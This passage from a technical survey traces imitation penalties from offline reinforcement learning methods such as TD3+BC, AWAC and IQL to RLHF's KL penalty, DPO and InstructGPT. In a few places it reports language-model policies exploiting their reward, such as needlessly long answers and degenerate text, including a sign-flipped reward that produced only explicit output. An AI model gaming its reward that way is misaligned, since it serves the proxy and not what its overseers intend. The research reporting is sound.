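CQL trains its critic to give low values to actions outside the data. Fisher-BRC first trains a separate model of the logged behavior and builds its critic around that model. TD3+BC and Fisher-BRC differed by 4.7 points, far less than the variation between runs, so they performed equally well, but TD3+BC took less than a third of the time. CQL's total is less certain, because Fujimoto and Gu ran its published code and got lower scores than its developers had reported.

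TD3+BC's advantage over cloning varied with the data. On Hopper data from a medium-quality policy, TD3+BC scored 99.5 and cloning 30.0. On expert HalfCheetah data, the scores were nearly equal, at 105.7 and 105.2, because a copy of an expert leaves little to improve. On random HalfCheetah data, TD3+BC reached only 10.2, compared with 21.7 for CQL and 32.2 for Fisher-BRC, probably because it stayed close to random actions.

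Removing the imitation term ruined performance on all but some of the random datasets, which cover a wide range of actions. Removing the critic term leaves plain cloning, and TD3+BC never scored below that. Changing α between 2 and 3 made practically no difference. Some tasks got worse at α = 1, which gives more imitation, and some at α = 4, which gives less. Rescaling the states mattered least.

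Fujimoto and Gu wanted so few changes for a practical reason. CQL and Fisher-BRC also changed the network architecture and other details of their base algorithm, and without those changes their scores fell sharply on many tasks. In online learning, a researcher can check such details with a quick experiment, but in offline learning, checking them means running the robot, which the method is supposed to avoid.

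Fujimoto and Gu found instability in every offline method they tested, including TD3+BC. A trained policy could do well on average and still fail badly in some of its ten test episodes. Performance also jumped between evaluations near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped. TD3 trained online had little of either problem. The actor is deterministic, so random action choices can't explain the failures. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policy drifts into states the dataset doesn't cover, as a behavior-cloned policy does.

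### ReBRAC: separate weights for actor and critic

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far TD3+BC could go with improvements that other offline methods had since adopted. Their version, ReBRAC, keeps the actor's imitation term with a weight β₁ and adds a second term to the critic's target:

r + γ · [ Q(s′, π(s′)) − β₂ · (π(s′) − a′)² ]

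Here a′ is the action that the log records for the next state. If the actor would choose a different action there, the critic assigns a lower value to the step that led to that state. BRAC, the earlier framework behind the name, gave both penalties the same weight. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches on some tasks, and *layer normalization*, which keeps signals inside the critic network in a steady range.

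Besides the three walking robots, the team tested a four-legged robot that earns reward only at the goal of a maze, and a simulated hand on the four tasks that DAPG had learned. The table gives average scores.

| Version | Walking robots | Mazes | Hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, original settings | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| TD3+BC, tuned for each dataset | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
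| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| ReBRAC with one shared weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| ReBRAC without the critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| ReBRAC without layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| ReBRAC without the actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

The bottom row shows the damage from extrapolation error. When the actor was free to choose any action, the algorithm learned almost nothing in the mazes or with the hand, even with a penalized critic and all the other improvements. By contrast, separate penalty weights for actor and critic, the most distinctive feature of ReBRAC's design, added only 0.6 points on average. Most of its lead over TD3+BC came from changes unrelated to imitation, such as layer normalization and, in the mazes, an extra layer and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99. Tarasov and colleagues cite evidence that layer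 normalization prevents extreme extrapolation by the critic, so it may address the same problem as the imitation term, but through the critic rather than the actor.

ReBRAC also failed on some datasets. Given only human demonstrations of the door, hammer and ball tasks, it scored between 0.0 and 0.2. DAPG had learned all three tasks with 25 human demonstrations each, but it could also learn by trial and error.

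Some variants of TD3+BC relax the imitation weight after offline training. SelfBC replaces the logged actions in the imitation term with those of a slowly moving average of the policy's past versions.

### Flow Q-Learning: a better model of the data

Squared distance works poorly when the log contains several good actions for the same situation. Suppose half of the recorded drivers avoided an obstacle by steering to −0.8 and half by steering to +0.8. The average penalty is 1.28 for an actor that steers to +0.8 but only 0.64 for one that drives straight into the obstacle, so the imitation term favors an action that no driver took.

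Flow Q-Learning, which Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, introduced, begins with a more flexible behavior clone. A *flow model* starts from random numbers z and moves them to an action in ten small steps. Different random numbers lead to different actions, so the clone can steer left on some draws and right on others. A second network, the actor, turns the same random numbers into an action in a single step and maximizes

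Q(s, π(s, z)) − α · ‖π(s, z) − clone(s, z)‖²

Here α is the weight on imitation, so a larger α means more imitation, the reverse of its meaning in TD3+BC. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty compares the actor with a cloned model instead of with individual logged actions. But it also depends on the distance between actions, whereas a KL divergence compares only their probabilities.

The alternative, training the flow model itself to maximize the critic's value, is slow and often unstable because the gradient has to pass back through all ten steps. On 50 simulated tasks from a newer benchmark, OGBench, the per-category scores average 44% success for Flow Q-Learning, 29% for the version that trains the flow model directly, and 31% for ReBRAC. Flow Q-Learning gained the most over ReBRAC where a four-legged robot had to move a ball to a goal (60% against 0%) and where a humanoid robot had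 to cross a medium-sized maze (58% against 22%). ReBRAC did better in the largest maze (26% against 9%) and on the hand tasks from D4RL (an average score of 59 against 52).

### Re-evaluations under matched tuning

Comparisons of offline methods favor those whose developers tested more settings. Researchers usually choose settings such as α by running many trained policies in the simulator and reporting the best, although an offline learner supposedly has no simulator. Tarasov and colleagues measured the effect of this selection on the walking robots. With one randomly chosen setting, ReBRAC averaged 62.0 and IQL, a rival method, averaged 65.0. Picking the best of ten settings raised ReBRAC to 75.6 and IQL to 73.6.

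Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, included tuning in the evaluation. They fixed a range of settings for each of ten methods, trained 20 policies per method and dataset, and simulated a user who has eight of these policies and a limited number of trial episodes to choose between them. No method did well everywhere. ReBRAC was the best at some number of trial episodes on five of nine datasets, and IQL on four. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than others but a higher score in their best episode, so a few more trials could lead a user to choose a worse policy. The instability that Fujimoto and Gu described therefore also makes it harder to choose between offline policies.

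Jackson and colleagues then combined the two leading methods, IQL and ReBRAC. IQL imitates better logged actions more strongly. They replaced ReBRAC's squared distance with this weighted imitation, and the new method outperformed ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and did worse on one. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the trial episodes by choosing the settings from the dataset, and reports especially strong results with ReBRAC.

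*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tuned ten methods on up to 114 datasets, including ReBRAC but not TD3+BC. ReBRAC was competitive on data from a mixture of planners and trained policies, but much less so on human demonstrations. ACT, which imitates short sequences of actions and uses no reward, did best on the human demonstrations and also led the overall ranking for continuous control. In random selections of 15 of these datasets, the number Fujimoto and Gu used, a method other than the overall winner came first 21% of the time.

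The 2021 scores are also hard to compare with recent ones. In Jackson and colleagues' reproduction, TD3+BC scores 62.3 on medium-quality Hopper data, compared with 99.5 in 2021, while plain cloning rises from 30.0 to 55.7. Cloning has no critic that could go wrong, so the data has probably changed. Omi and colleagues warn that papers sometimes copy scores between versions of the benchmark. In the reproduction, the 15 scores total 1,161 for ReBRAC, 1,049 for IQL, 1,016 for TD3+BC and 788 for cloning.

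TD3+BC is therefore no longer among the strongest offline methods, but its design is still in use. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on Flow Q-Learning, describes TD3+BC's family of methods as among the simplest and most effective. Kang and colleagues give one reason the design has lasted. Across 26 tasks from two benchmarks, methods that constrain the policy carried over to new kinds of data better than methods that lower the critic's values.

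### What normalization could mean for reward models

RLHF has a similar problem with units. A reward model's scores have no natural scale, and the same β allows more drift from the SFT model when the scores are more spread out. Following TD3+BC, developers could divide the scores by a measure of their typical size before applying β.

The average absolute value would be a poor choice for dividing a reward model's scores, though. Suppose one reward model gives three answers scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 101, 102 and 103. Both models predict the same preferences and have the same best policy under a KL penalty, because a constant added to every score cancels out. But the average absolute score is 2 for the first model and 102 for the second, so this normalization would shrink the second model's score differences 51 times as much. The standard deviation is 0.8 for both, and Ibarz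 and colleagues used it to rescale their Atari reward model.

Rescaling can also discard useful information. In the usual comparison model, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another is predicted to be preferred 73% of the time, but only 52% of the time if it scores 0.1 higher. If developers rescaled the scores for each prompt separately, a set of nearly equal answers would influence training as much as a set with a clear winner. They can avoid this by using the same divisor for all prompts.

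A common unit also doesn't determine how much imitation to use. Park and colleagues left out the normalization and had to search values of α from 3 to 30,000, with the highest ones for the hand tasks, where returns are much larger. They recommend turning normalization on for new tasks but still suggest a range of 0.03 to 10, because the best value depends on how good the logged behavior is. For a language model, it would also depend on how far the policy can move before the reward model's scores become unreliable, which the spread of the scores does not measure.

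## AWAC: imitating logged actions in proportion to how good they are

TD3+BC learns only from a fixed log, but robots often start with a log and then keep learning through practice. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied why existing methods handled this transition badly and designed AWAC, short for advantage weighted actor critic, to fix this. AWAC trains the policy purely by behavior cloning, with no separate imitation term, and gives each logged action a weight that grows with its advantage.

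### Why earlier methods stalled or got worse

The diagnosis comes from experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. The dataset held 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs by a policy trained to imitate the expert. Several algorithms were trained on this data and then trained further by interacting with the simulation.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm with no imitation term, gained little from the recordings. Even when its policy started as a clone, performance dropped at the start of practice. Extrapolation error caused the drop, as it did in TD3 without its imitation term. BEAR, an offline method that constrains the policy to stay near the data, started much higher but improved very slowly. Loosening its constraint brought back the initial drop.

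Nair and colleagues attributed BEAR's slow progress to its *behavior model*, a separate network that estimates how likely each action is in the data. Offline, this network only has to fit one fixed dataset. During practice, it has to fit a changing mixture of data from demonstrations, clones and successive versions of the policy. They found that its fit got worse as new data arrived, so the constraint was holding the policy close to an inaccurate estimate of the data. This evidence is a correlation on one simulated robot, but it suggested the design goal of keeping the constraint without the behavior model.

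DAPG and AWR (advantage-weighted regression, 2019) already worked without a behavior model. Both improved steadily on HalfCheetah, but they learned about ten times more slowly than actor-critic methods.

### From a constraint to weighted cloning

In each state, AWAC looks for the policy π with the highest average advantage among those close to the anchor μ, the mixture of behavior that produced all the data so far:

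maximize Σₐ π(a|s) · A(s, a), subject to KL(π ‖ μ) ≤ ε

This is a reverse KL. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty, λ · KL(π ‖ μ), so λ is the imitation weight. At the best policy, the derivative with respect to each action's probability is zero:

A(s, a) − λ · log [ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] − constant = 0

The constant is the same for every action in the state. Solving for π gives

π\*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp( A(s, a) / λ ) / Z(s)

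where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. RLHF and piKL have the same closed form. Using advantages instead of Q-values makes no difference, because the average that the advantage subtracts is the same for every action and cancels out.

The formula contains μ, so it seems to require a behavior model after all. AWAC avoids one through the way it fits its policy network π_θ to π\*. It minimizes the forward KL, KL(π\* ‖ π_θ), which is equivalent to maximizing

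Σₐ π\*(a|s) · log π_θ(a|s) = (1/Z(s)) · Σₐ μ(a|s) · exp( A(s, a) / λ ) · log π_θ(a|s)

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from μ, and the logged actions are exactly such draws. AWAC can therefore sample from the log and maximize the average of

exp( A(s, a) / λ ) · log π_θ(a|s)

This is behavior cloning with a weight on each example. Fitting the policy by reverse KL instead would have required a behavior model, to compute the probability of the policy's own actions under μ.

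AWAC also drops Z(s), which affects how much weight each state gets but not the relative weights of actions within a state. When Nair and colleagues estimated Z(s) from ten sampled actions and included it, success on a simulated door-opening task fell from 95% to 0%, perhaps because the estimates were too noisy.

### A batch of three actions

In the motor example from TD3+BC, suppose the log contains three commands for the same state, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, with values of 102, 100 and 98. If the policy's average value is 100, the advantages are +2, 0 and −2. At λ = 1, the weights are e² = 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e⁻² = 0.14. If the policy outputs the center of a bell curve of fixed width, the best fit is the weighted average of the commands.

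| λ | Share of 0.2 | Share of 0 | Share of −0.2 | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.20 |

No value of λ moves the command beyond 0.2. The critic may still wrongly predict 110 for a command of 1, but that prediction never enters the policy update, which evaluates only logged actions. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, although it shifted TD3+BC's balance. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes the result, as it does in RLHF. Nair and colleagues used a λ of 0.3 for robot hands and 1.0 for walking robots.

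The limit of 0.2 can move once practice begins. The policy chooses actions with some randomness, so it will sometimes try 0.25. That attempt joins the data and gets a large weight if it works well. The anchor therefore changes as the robot improves, whereas AlphaStar's clone stayed fixed.

AWAC differs from AWR mainly in how it estimates the advantage. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) explains that AWR learns its value function from the returns in the data, while its successors train a Q-function step by step, as TD3 does, which makes better use of old data.

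### Simulated hands and real robots

Nair and colleagues tested AWAC on three of the tasks that DAPG had learned with a simulated hand. They used the same 25 human demonstrations per task and added 500 trajectories from a behavior-cloned policy. Their reward was stricter than DAPG's, which gave partial credit for a partly open door.

| Task | Clone of all the data | AWAC after practice | Practice steps |
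|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 76% | 98% | 800,000 |
| Opening a door | 0% | 95% | 800,000 |
| Moving a ball | 1% | 54% | 4 million |

AWAC solved the pen task within 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of robot time. Most of the other methods made some progress on the pen task but could not open the door or move the ball in the time allowed.

AWAC didn't need good demonstrations. After training on Hopper data from a random policy, it scored 9.6 on the D4RL scale, and 500,000 steps of practice raised this to 62.8. But on medium-quality HalfCheetah data, the score rose only from 37.4 to 41.1.

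The team also ran AWAC on three physical robots. A three-fingered claw turned a valve, an arm opened a drawer with a hook, and a four-fingered hand moved an object to the center of a table. Each robot had 10 to 19 human demonstrations and 50 to 500 trajectories from a cloned policy. AWAC performed reasonably well before any practice and then improved steadily. SAC, with or without an added cloning loss, improved slowly or not at all. The team compared fewer methods on the robots than in simulation because physical trials take so long.

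### IQL: the same policy step with a safer critic

AWAC's policy update uses only logged actions, but its critic still evaluates actions that the policy chooses in the next state. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed this remaining exposure to extrapolation error. Their method, IQL, learns a value V(s) for each state by minimizing a lopsided squared error over the logged actions:

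weight · ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )², where the weight is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below

At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the plain average, which is 100 in the three-command example. At τ = 0.9 it rises to 101.5, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 102, the value of the best logged command. The critic's target is r + γ · V(s′), which doesn't involve the policy. Once the critic is trained, IQL extracts a policy with AWR's weighted cloning. IQL's exponent is β · (Q − V), where β is 1/λ, so a larger β means less imitation. IQL also caps the weights at 100.

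On D4RL's six maze datasets, where the learner has to combine pieces of different unsuccessful trajectories, IQL scored a total of 378.0, compared with 163.8 for TD3+BC and 107.7 for AWAC. On nine walking-robot datasets, AWAC totaled 450.7 without practice, slightly less than plain cloning at 466.7, while IQL reached 692.4. AWAC and IQL use nearly identical weighted cloning, so the differences between their scores probably come mostly from the critic.

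Kostrikov and colleagues also reran AWAC's hand experiments. After a million steps of practice, AWAC scored 70.3 on the pen, 30.1 on the door and 2.7 on the ball, while IQL scored 60.7, 32.3 and 31.0 on the same tasks. If these scores are comparable to Nair and colleagues' success rates, AWAC's result on the door was much harder to reproduce than its result on the pen.

### The case against weighted cloning

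The strict limit in the three-command example is useful when a command of 0.3 makes the robot fall. But if 0.3 is better than 0.2, the same limit prevents an offline learner from learning this. TD3+BC can reach 0.3 with a smaller imitation weight, because it follows the critic's slope beyond the data.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this matters. They trained a critic without involving a policy and then extracted policies from it in different ways, including AWR and an additive objective in the style of TD3+BC:

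Q(s, average action of π) + α · log π(a|s)

They tested eight environments with two kinds of critic each, varied the amount of data, and tuned α separately for every case, which took 15,488 runs. The additive objective matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. The gap was widest on data from policies that had explored without trying to do the task. On one such dataset for a walking robot, the additive objective scored 191 and AWR scored 99. On ordinary Hopper data, the two scored about the same, at 52 and 53. AWR did better in one image-based manipulation setting, 23 to 20.

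Park and colleagues give two explanations besides the restriction to logged actions. The first is that exponential weights let a few examples dominate, since an example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². In the three-command batch at λ = 1, the weighted examples are equivalent to only 1.3 equally weighted ones. The second is that AWR can overfit, as it did badly with strong weights on a small maze dataset.

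The weights are also always positive, so the objective never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. In the example, good and bad commands compete for probability because they belong to the same state, but in a real robot log almost every state occurs just once. A large enough network could then memorize the action recorded in each state, whatever its weight, and AWR would reduce to plain cloning.

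Park and colleagues concluded that practitioners should always use the additive objective instead of weighted cloning. Later work supports a weaker version of this advice. Jackson and colleagues built a hybrid of IQL and ReBRAC that outperformed IQL at every tuning budget on seven of nine datasets, so following the critic's slope helped, as Park and colleagues would predict. The hybrid also usually beat ReBRAC, so weighting the imitation helped too.

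The additive objective also needs a critic that takes the action as an input, but some methods learn only the value of states. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses one of these methods and estimates the advantage of an action as V(s′) − V(s), the change in value that followed it. In an unpredictable environment, this estimate credits the action for good luck, but it is enough for AWR. The paper uses AWR because it stays among the logged actions.

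In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested how much tuning AWR needs by trying 64 combinations of learning rate and weight strength. In a medium-sized maze, 66% of the combinations came within a tenth of the best success rate with one critic, but only 3% did with another. With a critic called QRL, the share was 59%. QRL needed an added model of the environment to use the additive objective, and the share then fell to 2%. The added model may explain part of that drop, but a blanket rule against AWR looks too strong.

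The initial drop that motivated AWAC still occurs with newer methods. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) found that policies from several newer offline methods, including IQL, often got worse when SAC took over their training, even with very large datasets. Continuing with TD3+BC avoided the drop but led to worse final policies. Their method trains the offline critic so that its slopes point toward likely, successful actions in the data. SAC could then improve the policy without an initial drop on all six tasks they tried.

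### DPO: solving the same formula for the reward

Language model developers have used the closed form in the opposite direction. With a reward r for answer y to prompt x, and β as the imitation weight, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π\*(y|x) / μ(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) presents this step as the core of direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The anchor μ is usually the SFT model. Under the formula, every policy is the best one for some reward, so developers can fit the policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model.

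Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that predicts human choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log [ π(y₁|x) / μ(y₁|x) ] − β · log [ π(y₂|x) / μ(y₂|x) ] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). DPO adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The predicted chance of the recorded choice is then only 53%. Raising it to 73% would require the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold from its value under the SFT model.

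Unlike weighted cloning, DPO trains the policy to make bad examples less likely. However, its loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

### Advantage-weighted training for language models

Other methods for language models compute weights from advantages, as AWAC does. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reward-weighted regression, an ancestor of AWR, to connect supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In this view, fine-tuning on selected good answers is weighted cloning, with a weight of one for good answers and zero for all others.

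*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains a small model on several answers to each problem, weighting each answer in proportion to exp(A/τ), where τ plays the role of λ. It separately penalizes the probability of wrong answers, which compensates for the weights never being negative.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, apply the idea to the whole reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, and they cite AWR and DPO as sources for their derivation. Besides the usual KL penalty toward the SFT model π₀, PPO, a common algorithm for that stage, limits the size of each update to keep the policy near its current version πₜ. As πₜ moves away from π₀, fewer policies satisfy both restrictions. The researchers' method, DAR, replaces them with two reverse KL penalties that can be traded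 off against each other:

average advantage − β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) ]

The solution has the familiar form, with a blend of the two models as its anchor:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α · πₜ(y|x)^(1−α) · exp( A(x, y) / β )

DAR samples several answers to each prompt from πₜ and takes each answer's reward minus the group's average as its advantage. It then fits π\* by forward KL, as AWAC does, which gives a weighted fine-tuning objective:

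( π₀(y|x) / πₜ(y|x) )^α · exp( A(x, y) / β ) · log π(y|x)

The first factor reduces the weight of answers that have become much more likely than under the SFT model. At α = 0.1, an answer that is now ten times as likely loses about 21% of its weight. Because the current model keeps producing new answers, DAR is less confined to old data than offline weighted cloning.

The advantage weights can be extremely uneven. In DAR, He and colleagues rescale advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and cap the total weight; a cap of 20 worked best. If we ignore the first factor and set β to 0.05, a value from their ablations, an answer just 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches that cap. An answer equally far below average gets a weight of 0.05. At these settings, DAR comes close to keeping the better answers and discarding the rest.

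In the main experiments, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, using feedback from a larger language model. A third model compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. DAR won 92.4% of these comparisons on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, a PPO variant that needs no value network, and 78.8% for PPO. Summarization accounted for most of the lead over GRPO (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were practically equal on harmlessness. The gains were smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. DAR scored 8.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 8.43 for GRPO and 8.33 for the starting model.

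Optimizing the same two-anchor objective with ordinary reinforcement learning was less stable, and in one version the reward collapsed, so the weighted-cloning step itself seems to help. The SFT anchor also mattered. Lowering α improved performance and made answers longer, but at α = 0, with no pull toward the SFT model, the policy began to exploit the reward. Its answers became needlessly long, and 8% never reached an end marker.

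## From dialogue agents to InstructGPT: how the imitation term reached language models

DPO and DAR both build on a KL penalty toward the SFT model. OpenAI's researchers took this penalty from work on computer-generated melodies and chatbots, and that work had taken it from control theory. DQfD, AlphaStar and TD3+BC are not part of this lineage, although their objectives look similar.

### From control theory to melodies

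*KL control* is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences, citing work by Todorov (2007), Kappen and colleagues (2012), Rawlik and colleagues (2012), and Fox and colleagues (2015). Rawlik and colleagues had used the policy from the previous training iteration as the prior, and Fox and colleagues had used a uniformly random one. *Sequence Tutor* used a network trained on human data, so its prior was a behavior clone.

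The clone learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs, but its own melodies were dull, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessive repetitions. Jaques and colleagues froze one copy and trained another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key. They maximized

average reward / c − KL(π ‖ μ)

Multiplying by c gives the common form, so c is the imitation weight and plays the same role as β in RLHF.

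This reverse KL penalty combines two incentives:

−KL(π ‖ μ) = average of log μ(a|s) + entropy of π

The log-probability term rewards notes the clone is likely to play, and the entropy term rewards variety. Suppose two notes satisfy the rules equally well and the clone plays them 60% and 40% of the time. With the log-probability alone, the best policy always plays the more common note, but adding the entropy makes it keep the 60–40 split.

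One version of Sequence Tutor used only the log-probability, and two used the full KL penalty. All three nearly eliminated the repetitions, and listeners preferred their melodies to the clone's. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. On average, the frozen clone gave that network's notes a probability of about 2.6%, no better than random choice among the 38 possible actions. Listeners rated one KL version about the same as the log-probability version and the other lower, so the experiment doesn't show that the full penalty is better than the log-probability bonus.

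A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, showed a limit of the method. The network learned to earn reward by writing trivial molecules or long chains of carbon atoms, and the team had to add penalties for these by hand. Carbon was already very common in the behavior-cloned network's output, so the imitation term probably did little to discourage such chains.

### Learning from recorded conversations

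*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) used KL control to train chatbots offline, so that the researchers could test a bot before it talked to people. The dataset held 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. The reward came mostly from signs that the person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and laughter, but the bot also earned reward for asking questions.

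Each word was an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000, so the log covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. Extrapolation error does the most damage in this setting. The researchers penalized divergence from a pretrained dialogue model and compared the result with ordinary offline Q-learning. They also adapted BCQ, an earlier offline method from Fujimoto and others that chooses only among actions that a model of the data proposes.

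People chatted with each bot and rated it on five seven-point scales. The summed ratings were 11.9 for Q-learning without a penalty, 10.6 for the BCQ adaptation, and 14.0 to 14.7 for the three versions with KL control. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, often producing nonsense. KL control made its sentences more plausible and its tone more polite and cheerful. The KL-trained bots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they started from, but their quality ratings were no better. The penalty prevented most of the damage from reinforcement learning, but the reward was too crude to improve the quality ratings.

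This project is also the closest documented link between RLHF and TD3+BC. Jaques and colleagues thank Scott Fujimoto for advice, and Shixiang Gu co-authored both KL-control papers. OpenAI had already been using the KL penalty for two years when Fujimoto and Gu published TD3+BC, so the two methods draw on some of the same earlier work, but neither penalty comes from the other.

### OpenAI adds a reward model and an adaptive weight

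Ziegler and colleagues cite both KL-control papers as the source of their penalty. They replaced the hand-written rewards with a model trained on human comparisons. They also replaced the fixed log of conversations with text that the policy generated during training. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

They also printed samples from a policy trained for positive sentiment without the penalty, which were strings of words such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced similar gibberish, since the bonus only rewards randomness.

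Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the anchor, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore set a target distance and let β adjust itself:

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

For positive sentiment, the target was a KL divergence of 10 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the measured KL is 15, the relative error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, so doubling β would take 35 such steps. If the KL is 9.5, β falls by 0.5%, which lets the policy move further from the anchor. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the anchor, which is a factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

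The controller removes the dependence on the reward's scale. If every reward were ten times as large, β would settle at ten times its old value to hold the same distance, and the best policy would not change. But someone still has to choose the target distance. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for vivid descriptions. For summaries, they went back to fixed weights of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

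A coding error during the project showed that the KL penalty could keep the model's language natural without ensuring that its goal was a good one. The error reversed the sign of the reward and changed the penalty in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. Because labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English.

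Stiennon and colleagues cite the 2019 dialogue paper for their KL term, which kept the policy near a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They used a fixed β of 0.05. They also gave the value function its own network, because its updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Untrained critics had caused the same problem in the block-stacking experiments and in SCC.

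*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a follow-up project at OpenAI, calls its supervised models "BC models", for behavior cloning. Its researchers still controlled the distance, but by hand. They mostly used a β of 0.02, which they chose informally to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable.

### InstructGPT's two imitation terms

InstructGPT, the 2022 system that applied RLHF to a broad range of instructions, added a second imitation term. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and fine-tuned it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They trained the reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then maximized

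average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The second is over text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so it is a behavior cloning loss with weight γ.

The program applies the KL penalty to each token. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the SFT model gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, which add up to 1.39, the log-ratio for the whole answer. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the token-level and answer-level penalties are equivalent as long as later rewards are not discounted.

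Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. They added the pretraining loss because RLHF had lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation.

| | KL penalty | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Answers the policy has just written | Stored text |
| Direction of KL | Reverse | Forward |
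| Weight | β = 0.02 | γ = 27.8 |
| Nearest parallel in control | AlphaStar's penalty toward its human clone | DQfD's margin loss on recorded games |

The weights multiply different quantities, so their sizes are not comparable. In tests, β values of 0 and 2 gave poor results, while values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Even at β = 0.02, an answer that has become 22,000 times as likely as under the SFT model loses only 0.2 points of reward. In the reward model's units, a difference of 0.2 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer 55% of the time.

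The pretraining loss greatly reduced the drops on the public tests and hardly changed labelers' preferences, though InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β enough to reduce the drops instead lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

Two features of the KL penalty probably explain this. It compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it has little direct influence on skills those prompts seldom require. It also pulls the policy toward the SFT model, which may already have lost some of GPT-3's skills. The pretraining loss covers much more varied text and doesn't depend on the SFT model. But it doesn't directly penalize a strange answer that exploits the reward model, because no such answer appears in the stored text. Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with frozen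 reward models showed the same gap in DQfD's margin loss.

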